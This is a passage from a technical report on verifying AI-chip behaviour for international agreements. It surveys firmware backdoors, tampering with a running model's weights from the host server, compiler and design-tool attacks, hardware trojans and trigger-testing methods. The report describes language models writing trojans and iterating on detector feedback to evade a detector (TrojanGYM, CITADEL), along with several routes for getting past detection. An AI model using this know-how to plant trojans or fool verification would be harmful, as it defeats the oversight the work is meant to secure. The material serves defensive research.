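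Shen and Qin found something similar in AMD's chip, an undocumented set of fuses that can hold the fingerprint of another public key. If anyone programs them, the chip trusts that key instead of AMD's. A large customer might want this to sign its own firmware, and an intelligence agency might want it too. An agreement that required vendors to declare every function would have to cover such settings, even if every chip ships with them unused.

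A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate chip that lets staff run a server remotely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that BMCs can install firmware even when the server is off. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the BMC firmware they examined and built nine working exploits.

Such firmware is too large to check thoroughly by hand. In *Broken Trust*, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) count 8.9 million lines of C in one BMC's firmware, more than the 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel. A reviewer who read 150 lines an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need 37 years to read the BMC's firmware. Companies that distribute firmware often can't check it either. Red Hat says in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has little or no visibility into other vendors' compiled firmware, which it usually just passes on.

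### Attacks on AI servers in 2026

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how an attacker with access below the operating system could alter a running AI model. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the company's researchers remotely changed a model's parameters so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attacks took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of them.

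Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, the ordinary server that manages the GPUs. The host's software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors all affect the running model. As with Warnecke's trojan, checking the stored model would not reveal the tampering, but Eclypsium's attackers didn't need an altered chip.

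Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. But its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration, and two independent specialists endorsed the findings. Nvidia responded that strong memory protections block this route. That may well be true for an owner who wants the protections on, but if a prover can turn them off, the verifier needs trustworthy evidence of their settings.

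Rerunning some of the declared work on separate hardware would easily expose a crude change. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A change that affected only a few topics would be much harder to find with random samples.

Limits that a vendor builds into its chips can also fail. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) presents a way to unlock the full computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory of the CMP 170HX, a restricted Nvidia card sold for cryptocurrency mining. If an agreement capped a chip's speed in a similar way, the prover would have a reason to look for such an exploit, so the verifier would have to measure the speed independently.

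### Nothing checks the first code to run

Attestation builds on a chain that begins when the chip powers up. The first code to run measures the second piece before starting it, the second measures the third, and so on. If *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the record so far, each step adds the next piece of code:

*h*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = Hash(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, code<sub>*i*+1</sub>).

A change to any later piece of code alters the final value, provided the earlier code measured it correctly. But nothing runs before the first piece to measure it. If a vendor wrote the first piece so that it sometimes recorded the hash of approved firmware while loading something else, the report would show nothing wrong, and adding measurements later in the chain wouldn't help.

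The vendor also decides which keys count as genuine. A verifier accepts an AMD report because a chain of certificates connects the chip's key to AMD's root key. A dishonest vendor could issue a certificate for a key stored on the prover's laptop and not in any chip. To guard against this, both sides could record each chip's public key at delivery and reject any key that isn't on the list.

AMD's version numbers leave another gap. Shen and Qin note that the signing key depends on the firmware's version number, not its contents, which allows AMD to release several builds under one number. A vendor could use this to give one customer a special build whose attestation reports looked normal. Deriving the key from a hash of the firmware would expose the substitution. However, every small revision would then change the key, and newer firmware could no longer calculate the keys of older versions,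 an ability AMD uses to support rollbacks.

### Whether to patch or freeze the firmware

Inspectors can trust the first piece of code only if they examine it from outside the chip. If the designers store it permanently in the silicon, inspectors can take apart sample chips, read the bits under a microscope and compare them with the agreed code. A 64-kilobyte program has about 524,000 bits, which is few enough to check. Anyone else with a microscope can also read the bits, so the code must not contain secrets. AMD broke this rule with the CMAC key, and again with a decryption key that is the same in every Milan chip. Storing the code permanently also means that mistakes in it can't be corrected.

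For the code that can change, one safeguard is to require several signatures on every update. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through a chip, and states could do the same for updates by each holding a signing key. But every extra signature delays urgent repairs, and a party that benefits from a flaw can refuse to sign. Extra signatures also would not have stopped EntrySign, because all of the original signatures remain valid for an altered file with the same hash. The parties would need to agree on the hash function and check how the chip uses it.

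A **public log** would make it harder to target one customer with a malicious update. The vendor would publish the hash of every release in a list that nobody can secretly edit, and the chip would refuse firmware that wasn't on it. After EntrySign, Linux began doing something similar, checking AMD microcode against a list of approved hashes in its public source code. That protects an honest owner, but a prover can remove the check from its own copy of Linux, so a verification chip would have to do the checking itself. A log also can't show whether a release is safe. To check that, inspectors would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the published firmware, and even then a compromised compiler could add code that isn't in the source.

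**Key revocation** limits the damage after someone steals a signing key. Shen and Qin's map of Milan's fuses shows settings for revoking three numbered keys, with each setting stored three times in case a fuse fails. Revocation can't be undone, and a chip can run out of replacement keys. Someone who can revoke every key could also stop the chip from accepting any firmware, which is the remote shutdown that a prover fears. The chip must reject old firmware as well as old keys. Milan doesn't reject old versions of the firmware that loads first, so Shen and Qin could install one that still had a valid AMD signature.

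The parties could also allow **no updates at all**. The chip that inspectors examined would then run the same code for as long as the agreement lasted, so the vendor could not use an update to compromise it, but could not fix its flaws either. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw, separate from EntrySign, that could corrupt a protected virtual machine's record of where it is in memory. AMD had to issue firmware for it. A server that received no updates would have kept both flaws, and the prover would have known about them once they were published.

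The risk of freezing a chip depends heavily on how much code it runs. If one line in every 10,000 contained an exploitable mistake, the BMC firmware that Matrosov and Pagani measured would have about 890 of them, so freezing it would be reckless. At that rate, a 5,000-line program would have a 61% chance of containing none, and careful review could improve those odds considerably. The traffic-hashing chip might need little more code than that.

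For such a chip, the parties could rule out remote updates and replace the whole device when someone finds a serious flaw. Both sides would examine the replacements as they did the originals. This would be slow, and the verifier would need another source of evidence in the meantime, but a data centre might need only a few of these devices. AI chips are too numerous and too expensive to replace for every bug, so they will probably keep receiving updates. A verifier that relies on their reports will therefore also have to monitor the vendor's releases for as long as the agreement lasts.

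## Compromised design tools and bought-in circuits: Thompson's compiler attack applied to chips

A verifier that has the source code of a chip's firmware still has to trust the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Similar programs turn the chip's design into a layout. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler can add a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

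### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing copy to build the next version. Thompson began with a harmless example of what this allows. In C, "\n" stands for a new line, and he wanted to add "\v" for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler didn't recognise "\v", so he wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source code and built a new version. That version recognised "\v", so he could replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number no longer appeared in the source, but it still passed from each version of the compiler to the next.

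A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson added code to a compiler so that, when it compiled Unix's login program, the program would also accept a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. He built this version once, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source. When the installed compiler compiled the clean source, it produced another compromised compiler, which still put the backdoor into the login program.

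Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. He added that he could also have attacked a processor's microcode, where a backdoor would be almost impossible to detect.

### Compiling twice with different compilers

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a test for this attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the details and proved that the test is sound under stated assumptions. Suppose *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its source code and *T* is a compiler from an unrelated supplier. Writing *T*(*s*) for the program that *T* produces from *s*, the inspector compiles the source twice:

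*B* = *T*(*s*)

*C* = *B*(*s*)

*B* will not match *A* bit for bit, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But *B* and an untampered *A* should both behave as *s* specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If the supplier built *A* by having it compile its own source, *C* should therefore be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor, the two files will differ because *C* will not contain it.

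*T* can be slow and can even contain backdoors of its own, provided they don't affect this test. The prover and the verifier could each supply a *T*, so a backdoor would escape detection only if both compilers reproduced it exactly.

Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. He had trouble recreating the copy of GCC that came with Red Hat's Fedora system, even with the company's help, because distributors don't always record exactly how they built a program. A match proves only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for backdoors.

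### Why chip design tools are harder to check

A synthesis tool, which turns hardware code into a netlist, plays much the same role as Thompson's compiler. A compromised one could recognise the signing circuit of the traffic-hashing chip and add a few gates that leak the key. A layout tool could do the same one step later. Design tools are ordinary software, so a compromised C compiler could add the backdoor to a tool whenever its maker builds a new release. Neither the chip's source code nor the tool's would then contain the backdoor.

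*TPAD* (2015) presents a defence for when the synthesis tool, layout tool and foundry may all be hostile. But it depends on a trusted source design, which a hostile vendor would not supply.

*HeisenTrojans* (2023) describes a design file that takes over an engineer's computer by exploiting a bug in the tool that opens it. The file contains no trojan circuitry, so programs that check designs find nothing wrong with it. The seller of an IP core could use such a file against a chip company, and a prover could use one against the inspectors who receive its design. Inspectors should open a prover's design files only on isolated computers.

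Double-compiling would also work on a design tool, but only for someone who has its source code. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most professional chip design software, and they keep the source secret. Wheeler suggests that an organisation many users trust could run the test on closed software and publish hashes of the programs that pass.

Inspectors would also want to check the tool's output. Running the same hardware code through another company's tool will produce a different netlist, because there are many correct ways to build a circuit from gates. An equivalence checker can prove that two netlists compute the same function, but it is another closed tool, perhaps from the same company. Even the same tool may produce a different layout the second time, since layout programs search for good positions partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. If the designers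 record the seed, settings and tool version, inspectors should be able to repeat the run.

Wheeler says finished chips are even harder to compare, because they have small defects and companies keep parts of the layout secret even from the chips' designers. A designer may work with one version of a standard cell while the foundry prints another.

Somlo (2023), in *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down*, avoided several of these problems by using an FPGA and open-source tools. Somlo had outlined the procedure in *Field Stripping a Weapons System* (2019). It starts by double-compiling a C compiler, which is then used to build the hardware tools. Those tools produce the configuration file that turns the FPGA into a working computer. The computer can then run the same tools to rebuild its own configuration.

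Somlo's computer runs Fedora, but at only 50 megahertz. At that speed, a 100-gigabit link delivers 2,000 bits per clock cycle, far more than such a small device could hash, though it could sign the daily report. The larger FPGA Somlo wanted to use next still needed closed tools in 2023. Some hardware that people think of as open also contains closed parts. One of the builders of Novena, an open-source laptop, writes in bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that no modern computer can start without running several pieces of closed firmware.

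An FPGA makes an attack by the foundry harder because the foundry can't know where on the chip the important bits will end up, as Somlo argues in *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer*, a project page begun in 2019. The parties could strengthen this protection by choosing the layout seed together after the foundry has delivered the FPGAs. But an FPGA can contain a hidden way to rewrite its configuration, as Actel's did, so Somlo goes too far in saying that the worst the foundry can do is make the computer fail.

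### Trojans inside bought-in circuits

A company that buys an IP core may receive only a netlist or a finished layout, and Wheeler notes that its contract may forbid it from seeing how the core works internally. The seller can therefore hide a trojan more easily than the company's own engineers can.

The insides of standard cells are even less visible, because a netlist names each cell and shows its connections but not its transistors. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, July 2026) presents software that finds cells whose inputs rarely take certain values and hides a small sequence detector inside them, without changing the netlist. The cell works normally until a chosen series of these rare inputs arrives, and then it gives a wrong output.

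Saravanan and colleagues put such trojans into four designs, from a serial-port controller with 1,990 gates to an AES circuit with 160,756. They then tried to find the trojans with up to 100,000 random inputs, two methods of choosing tests that target rare signals, two learned detectors and an equivalence checker. All of these failed, but the learned detectors and the equivalence checker could not have succeeded, because they examined only the netlists, which were identical to the clean ones.

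An inspector who looked inside the cells would probably do much better. The published area figures imply that each altered cell grew by roughly the area of four to nine average gates, which would be obvious to anyone who compared its drawing with a normal one. A library typically has a few hundred kinds of cell, most with no more than a few dozen transistors, so inspectors can work out from each drawing what the cell does. They would need the drawings that the foundry prints, and would later have to confirm that the silicon matches them. Saravanan and colleagues made no chips and didn't test whether imaging or power measurements would reveal the trojans.

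### Looking for logic that does almost nothing

If the vendor hands over the full design, inspectors can look for logic that seems to have no purpose. They can run the design's normal tests and list the gates whose outputs never change. They can also calculate how often each wire can affect the result, and look more closely at the wires that rarely do. For example, if a circuit outputs 1 only when 24 wires are all 1, changing one wire affects the output only when the other 23 are all 1, which is true of one combination in 2<sup>23</sup>, or about 8.4 million.

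An attacker can get around this by checking the 24 bits in three groups of eight, one after another. Each wire then affects its own comparison in one case out of 128, which is not unusual. The search also flags many harmless gates, because circuits for factory testing and power saving rarely switch.

*VeriChat*, an assistant that University of Florida researchers published in July 2026, combines language models with open-source design tools. It found a three-byte trojan that works in this step-by-step way. It first found that the encryption circuit had seven more flip-flops than it needed, then ran a simulation in which the trigger made the circuit leak its key. The test was easy, since the researchers had planted the trojan themselves and given its registers names such as "trojan_armed". The paper's headline figure of 87.73% is the share of correct factual claims in the assistant's answers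 to 40 questions about hardware security, not a detection rate.

Counting flip-flops could still be useful for a verification chip if its specification is simple enough for inspectors to work out how many the chip should have.

### Learned detectors and trojans written by language models

On larger designs, software can learn what normal circuitry looks like. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, convert a netlist into two-input AND gates and inverters, train a model on the connections between them, and rank the gates by how unusual their connections are. The method doesn't need a clean copy of the design.

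On average, the most suspicious 10% of gates contained 60% of the trojan's gates. In the largest design, with 9.87 million gates, they contained 154 of the trojan's 171. Finding one of these might lead an inspector to the rest, but looking at all 987,000 gates in that 10% would take about 2,700 hours at ten seconds each. On two smaller circuits, the top 10% contained only 10% and 12% of the trojan, about what random selection would give. The public benchmark circuits also lacked real chips' factory-test logic, which can look like a trojan and cause false alarms.

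Other detectors learn from labelled examples of clean and altered designs, but public collections of these examples are small. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such detector, GNN4TJ, was originally trained on only 23 designs. It caught none of 14 trojans written by language models, and on five of them it ran for more than four hours without an answer. Sreekumar and colleagues built an improved version, trained on 884 clean designs and 3,536 altered copies, that caught seven of the 14.

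They then had four language models write trojans to evade the improved detector. Each model had to put four kinds of trojan into four designs, making 64 cases in total. After each attempt, software checked whether the design still compiled and passed its normal tests. If the detector flagged the trojan, the model received the detector's scores and could try again, with a limit of four attempts per case.

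The models evaded the detector in 12.5% of cases at the first attempt and 36% by the fourth. The paper reports the remaining 64% as the detection rate, but that includes the roughly 40% of cases in which the model never produced a working design. About 60% of the working trojans evaded the detector. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, evaded it in 11 of 16 cases. Of its other five designs, four didn't work and the detector caught one.

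On these numbers, a clean result may be worth little. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a design contains a trojan. If its detector catches 60% of trojans and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If the detector catches only one in twelve, as it did with Claude's working designs, the chance falls only to 9%. A hostile vendor can test its trojans against any detector it can obtain, so a verifier has good reason to keep some of its detectors secret. Wheeler makes a similar suggestion about tools that search source code for deliberately misleading passages.

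Sreekumar and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because they expected it to refuse such requests. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) did use GPT-5, which wrote the code for 15 working trojans in five designs, including a processor and an AES circuit. A person chose the type of weakness and the signal to attack. Thangellamudi and colleagues say the trojans evade existing detectors but give no results from any detector.

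In the paper's tests, the altered designs worked normally through 100,000 random inputs. But in the one example whose code the paper prints, the trigger checks only 16 bits of each 16-byte block, along with some conditions on the circuit's state. Like VeriChat's three-byte trigger, this trigger would probably be too short for the traffic-hashing chip.

### Following secrets and proving behaviour

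Inspectors can also trace where the chip's secrets can go, without knowing what a trojan looks like. Information-flow tracking labels the bits of the signing key as secret, then gives the same label to every signal that could depend on them. If the label reaches a status light, the design has a leak, regardless of what triggers it or how rarely the trigger fires.

The inspectors have to let the label reach the signature, because every signature depends on the key. Tracking the key would therefore miss a chip that chooses its nonces so that valid signatures reveal the key to the prover. It would also miss a trojan that leaves traffic out of the hashes, since that trojan doesn't leak any secret.

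To rule out both, inspectors would have to prove that the circuit does exactly what its specification requires. A program called a model checker can do this for every possible input instead of a sample. The simplest version, bounded model checking, covers only a fixed number of clock cycles, so it would miss a counter that waits a year. Induction removes that limit. Let *P* be a statement about the circuit's state that guarantees correct outputs. The inspectors prove that *P* is true when the chip starts, and that

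if *P* is true in one clock cycle, it is true in the next.

*P* is then true for as long as the chip runs.

VeriChat's last step was a bounded check that the status light stays off when it should, and the check failed in the first cycle. The trigger takes three bytes, so the model checker probably started from a state in which the trojan was already active. If so, the result shows that the circuit can leak the key, but not that an attacker can reach that state after a normal restart.

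Popryho and colleagues point out that formal proof is feasible only for narrow classes of design, where the specification covers everything the design is allowed to do. They conclude that formal proof can't establish that a whole chip is free of trojans. This is probably right for an AI chip. The traffic-hashing chip is a better candidate for formal proof, because standard hash and signature algorithms have exact specifications. Its specification would also have to fix the timing of every output, since a trojan could otherwise leak the key by slightly delaying outputs.

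A proof could also show that the design always calculates its nonces by the agreed formula, which nobody can confirm by testing the finished chip. The proof would fail if the circuit instead used a secret shared with the prover.

Such a proof applies only to the design that the inspectors received. It can't rule out that the foundry later adds a capacitor or changes the dopants, or that a key leaks through power use. The software that produces the proof could be compromised too. To guard against this, the parties could require the software to write out every step in a form that a much simpler program can check, and each side could write its own checker.

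## Searching for a trigger by testing: MERO and its successors

The foundry may add something to a design that inspectors have proved correct, so inspectors also need to check the finished chip. The simplest check is logic testing. Inspectors feed the chip chosen inputs, called test patterns, and compare its outputs with the ones the specification requires. The test doesn't damage the chip, and small manufacturing differences don't affect the result, because each output bit is either right or wrong. Inspectors can't use logic testing to check outputs that the specification leaves open, such as random numbers.

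A test pattern exposes a trojan only if it fires the trigger and the payload's effect then reaches an output that the inspectors can read. Firing the trigger is usually the harder part. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to only one of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of *n* inputs.

### Why factory tests miss trojans

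Factories already run logic tests on their chips, but to find manufacturing faults. The usual model is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire stays at 0 or 1 whatever the circuit does. For each wire in the netlist, software searches for an input pattern that would give a wrong output if that wire were stuck. One pattern can check many wires, so a small circuit needs only about a hundred patterns.

The software works from the designer's netlist, which doesn't contain the foundry's additions, so it creates no tests for them. It also doesn't try to make several signals take unusual values at once, because detecting a stuck wire doesn't require that. Jain and colleagues add that the foundry often runs these tests itself, so it can see the test patterns and choose a trigger that none of them fires.

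*DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) tried a standard industrial tool, Synopsys TestMAX, on trojans whose triggers each combined four rarely active signals. Across four small circuits, the tool's test patterns fired 10% of the triggers on average. On a simple processor of 23,511 gates, the tool's 796 patterns fired none of the 100 triggers.

### How long random testing takes

Suppose a trigger fires only when *q* independent signals all take their rare values, each with probability *p*. A random test then fires it with probability *p*<sup>*q*</sup>. If *p* is one in ten, a four-signal trigger fires in one test in 10,000, and each additional signal makes the expected search ten times longer.

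| Trigger | Chance per random test | Average wait at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 signals, each active one time in ten | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10 microseconds |
| 8 such signals | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.1 seconds |
| 12 such signals | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 17 minutes |
| 16 such signals | 10<sup>−16</sup> | 116 days |
| One exact 64-bit value | 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | 585 years |

Factory testers usually run far fewer than a billion tests a second, because they load a chip's flip-flops one bit at a time through the test chain. If the chain has 1,000 flip-flops and runs at 100 megahertz, the tester can run 100,000 tests a second, and finding the 12-signal trigger takes 116 days instead of 17 minutes.

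Inspectors can't write a separate test for every possible trojan. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) calculates that a circuit of only 451 gates has about a billion possible four-signal triggers. The payload of each could act at many places in the circuit, which brings the number of possible trojans to about 100 billion.

### MERO: activating every rare signal many times

MERO doesn't try to guess the trigger. It assumes that the attacker will build one from rarely active signals, and activates each of those signals so often that some of them are likely to coincide. The procedure needs a clean netlist and a target number of activations, *N*:

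1. Simulate the netlist with 100,000 random patterns, and list every signal that takes one of its two values less than 20% of the time.
2. Count how many of these rare signals each pattern activates, and start with the pattern that activates the most.
3. Flip the pattern's bits one at a time. Keep a flip if the pattern then activates more of the rare signals that are still short of *N* activations.
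4. Add the pattern to the test set if it activates at least one such signal.
5. Go on to the next pattern, and stop when every rare signal has reached *N*.

A short calculation shows why this helps. If *T* random tests activate the first of the trigger's signals *N* times, then *Tp*<sub>1</sub> = *N*. The expected number of times that all *q* signals coincide is

*S* = *Tp*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>…*p*<sub>*q*</sub> = *Np*<sub>2</sub>…*p*<sub>*q*</sub>.

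*S* therefore grows in proportion to *N*. With *N* = 1,000 and signals that are each active one time in ten, a four-signal trigger is expected to fire once and an eight-signal trigger 0.0001 times. These numbers are a rough guide because MERO's patterns aren't random.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method in simulation on eight public ISCAS benchmark circuits, each with roughly 1,000 to 6,500 signals. They set *N* to 1,000 and sampled up to 100,000 random trojans for each circuit.

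| Test set | Two-signal triggers fired | Four-signal triggers fired | Four-signal trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory tests for stuck wires | 74.6% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO, 14,534 patterns on average | 99.4% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO needed about 85% fewer test patterns than random testing and detected somewhat more trojans. But random patterns also did well, which suggests that the trojans weren't hard to find. Four independent signals that are each active 20% of the time are all active at once in one of every 625 tests on average, or 160 times in 100,000.

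In about a tenth of cases, MERO activated the trigger but the wrong value never reached an output. Designers can reduce these misses by adding points where testers can read internal signals. In one small circuit, five such points improved detection by about 4%.

### Using solvers to combine rare signals

*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) found that MERO often misses its target. It activated some signals many thousands of times but almost never activated the rarest ones, because flipping single bits of a random pattern seldom produces the unusual input that activates them.

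Their method, TARMAC, uses a solver, which is a program that checks whether any input satisfies a set of logical conditions. TARMAC builds a graph in which each rare signal is a point and a line joins two signals if some input activates both. It then looks for the largest groups of signals that a single input can activate together, and uses the solver to find that input. An input that activates 50 rare signals at once fires any trigger built from those signals, including about 537 million eight-signal triggers.

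Lyu and Mishra compared the methods on nine designs, with 1,000 random eight-signal triggers in each. On average, random patterns fired 13.4% of the triggers, MERO 30.7% and TARMAC 93.1%. Excluding one circuit in which every method fired every trigger, the averages for random patterns and MERO fall to about 2.5% and 22%. On a MIPS processor, MERO fired 0.2% and TARMAC 95.6% with the same number of patterns.

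Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to generate the patterns. One example, *AdaTest* (2022), was a response to an earlier method that combined a solver with a genetic algorithm and was slow and used a lot of memory. In *DETERRENT*, the software chooses groups of rare signals, as TARMAC does. It adds one signal at a time and earns a reward equal to the square of the group's size, as long as one input can still activate the whole group. On the MIPS processor, DETERRENT fired 97% of four-signal triggers with 1,304 patterns, while TARMAC fired all of them with 25,000. Gohil and colleagues report an average 169-fold reduction in patterns, but nearly all of it comes from two easy circuits. On the other five, the reduction was between 1-fold and 5-fold.

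Jayasena and Mishra, in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, went back to using the factory's test-generation software. To test whether a wire is stuck at 0, this software has to find an input that sets the wire to 1. They therefore specified each rare signal as stuck at its common value, so that the software would find inputs that produce the rare one, and varied the input constraints to get *N* different patterns. Their tool could generate tests for a processor with about 498,000 signals, whereas MERO failed beyond about 100,000.

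These methods all work better if the trojan is already in the netlist, as it would be if a hostile vendor had to hand over its design. Lyu and Mishra's test patterns triggered eight of nine public benchmark trojans when generated from the clean netlist, and all nine when generated from the altered one. In an altered netlist, the trigger's output is an ordinary wire that never seems to reach 1, and the inspectors can use the solver to find an input that sets it to 1. This could quickly find a 64-bit trigger that random testing would need centuries to hit. It works less well if the trigger depends on the output of a hashing circuit, because nobody knows a practical way to work backwards through a good hash.

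### Trojans placed by someone who expects the test

These coverage figures come mostly from trojans whose triggers researchers picked at random from the rare signals of small public circuits. A foundry planting a trojan would choose its trigger more carefully. In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) took the attacker's side and chose triggers with software that was given the kind of test the defender would use but not the actual test patterns.

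| Who measured | Trojans | Triggers fired by MERO | Triggers fired by TARMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Four signals, random | 94% | Not yet invented |
| Lyu and Mishra | Eight signals, random | 31% | 93% |
| Jayasena and Mishra | One to six signals, random | 30% | 73% |
| Gohil and colleagues, in *ATTRITION* | Four signals, random | 20% | 86% |
| Gohil and colleagues, in *ATTRITION* | Four signals, chosen to evade tests | 10% | 25% |

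The rows use different circuits and different definitions of a rare signal, so the gaps between them partly reflect harder tests. But both methods did best in the papers that introduced them. The last two rows are more comparable, since only the attacker's choice of signals changed. Combining the patterns from all the logic-testing methods raised the last result only to 36%. In an AES encryption circuit of about 161,000 gates, 99% of the chosen trojans and 48% of the random ones escaped detection.

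Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the foundry altered a chip. A clean result lowers that chance to under 2% if the verifier's tests catch 86% of trojans, but only to about 8% if they catch 25%.

The experiments also generally assume that testers can set and read every flip-flop through the test chain, which Gohil and colleagues call the best case for the defender. On a verification chip, the same access could expose the signing key, so inspectors would have to run these tests before the chip held a key, and the vendor would then have to disable the chain permanently.

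### Testing a processor without its netlist

The buyer of a finished processor usually gets a manual but no netlist, so none of the methods above will work directly. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) gets the missing information from an open-source processor with the same instruction set, because such processors tend to share many unusual events, such as an arithmetic overflow or an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address.

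The researchers ran ordinary benchmark programs on a simulated open processor called mor1kx Cappuccino and listed the signals that were rarely active. Software traced each signal back to the instructions that affect it. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then described the rare event in words and wrote a short program to cause it. If the program didn't compile, ran forever or failed to cause the event, the model received the error and tried again. In the processor's control unit, the model caused 28% of the events when it had little more than the manual, and 62% once it had a structured list of instructions and feedback on its errors.

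The finished programs then ran on two other open processors, Marocchino and PicoRV32, which stood in for purchased ones. On Marocchino, they caused 253 (83%) of the 304 events that were active at most 5% of the time. On PicoRV32, they caused 86 (85%) of 101. For triggers that need several events, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the instruction fetch unit to nearly 100% in the decode and arithmetic units.

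These percentages measure the share of rare events that the programs caused in simulation, where the researchers could look inside the processor. They aren't detection rates for trojans. On a real chip, inspectors would see only each program's results, which they could compare with those of another processor. An attacker could also design a trigger that doesn't depend on rare events, such as one that waits for two particular 64-bit numbers in an ordinary addition. Nothing in that addition would be classified as rare by COVERT.

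Hasan and colleagues expect lower coverage on processors with features that the open design lacks, such as error correction. Server processors have many such features, so COVERT seems better suited to the small controllers in a verification device.

### Sequences, clocks and capacitors

These tests can detect some sequence triggers. Chakraborty and colleagues tried triggers that counted how often a rare condition occurred and fired after up to 32 stages. MERO's detection rate fell only from 93.6% to 87.7%, because a counter that never goes backwards eventually reaches its final stage.

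A trigger that resets after every wrong step is much harder to fire than one that keeps its count. If a condition occurs in one test out of 1,000, eight occurrences take about 8,000 tests, but eight in a row take about 10<sup>24</sup>, or 32 million years at a billion tests per second.

Time triggers, which *Bomberman* calls ticking timebombs, don't respond to test patterns, so a clean test shows only that they haven't fired yet.

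MERO explicitly leaves out analog triggers. The capacitor in A2 loses its charge within microseconds, so activating its wire 1,000 times over a long test would not trigger it. Inspectors could instead switch one wire at a time as fast as possible. At 100 million switches a second, switching a wire 500 times takes 5 microseconds, so testing a million wires would take 5 seconds. Finding the version of A2 that needs two wires to switch alternately would take 29 days, because a million wires form about 500 billion pairs. Both estimates are optimistic, because many internal wires can't switch that fast or independently of the others.

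### Limiting what the chip can receive

Restricting the inputs a chip receives in service may work better for a verifier than searching for the attacker's input in advance. If the chip accepts only short commands and retains nothing between them, inspectors can try every command it will ever receive. The device should cut its own power between commands to clear any memory the inspectors don't know about. If that takes a millisecond, one chip can try all 30-bit commands in 12 days, and a thousand chips can try all 40-bit commands in 13. This approach might suit a device that reports the state of a seal, but the traffic-hashing chip has to accept any data sent over the cable.

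The scrambling circuit suggested earlier also makes random testing of that chip far more informative. Normally, the prover can choose the chip's inputs in service, so inspectors learn little about its behavior there from a clean result on random inputs. If the scrambler makes the inputs random in service too, the test becomes a fair sample of what the chip will do.

Suppose a trojan fires on average *λ* times a day on random inputs. The chance that it doesn't fire for *t* days is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>, which is below 5% once *λt* exceeds 3. If the chip runs for 30 days at full speed without an error, the inspectors can be 95% confident that any such trojan fires less than once in ten days. The prover couldn't choose which day it fired, so the trojan would be of little use for hiding a particular training run.

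This reasoning fails if the trojan waits until day 31. A US patent, *System and Methods for Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, proposes resetting the hardware at intervals shorter than the tested period. After a clean 30-day test, the device would have to restart at least every 30 days. The test would also have to run at the highest traffic level the chip will face, since a trojan could count packets instead of clock cycles.

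The patent also proposes shuffling the order of instructions and encrypting data before it reaches an untrusted circuit. Encryption works for circuits that only store, move or hash data, but not for a processor, which has to read its real instructions. Shuffling protects a processor, but less strongly. Eight instructions that don't depend on one another can run in 40,320 different orders, so an attacker who repeats them a million times can expect to get the right order about 25 times.

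The parties could also move the signing circuit onto its own chip, which would receive only one 256-bit hash a day. The prover could still influence that hash. By making small changes to its traffic and recalculating the hash, a data centre could find a version whose hash contains 40 bits of its choosing after about a trillion attempts. The verifier can prevent this by supplying a fresh random number, which the device mixes into the hash after the day's traffic is complete. The prover then cannot control the value that reaches the signing chip, and a 40-bit trigger has a one-in-a-trillion chance of firing each day.

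## Comparing power and timing: IBM's chip fingerprints and the need for a trusted reference

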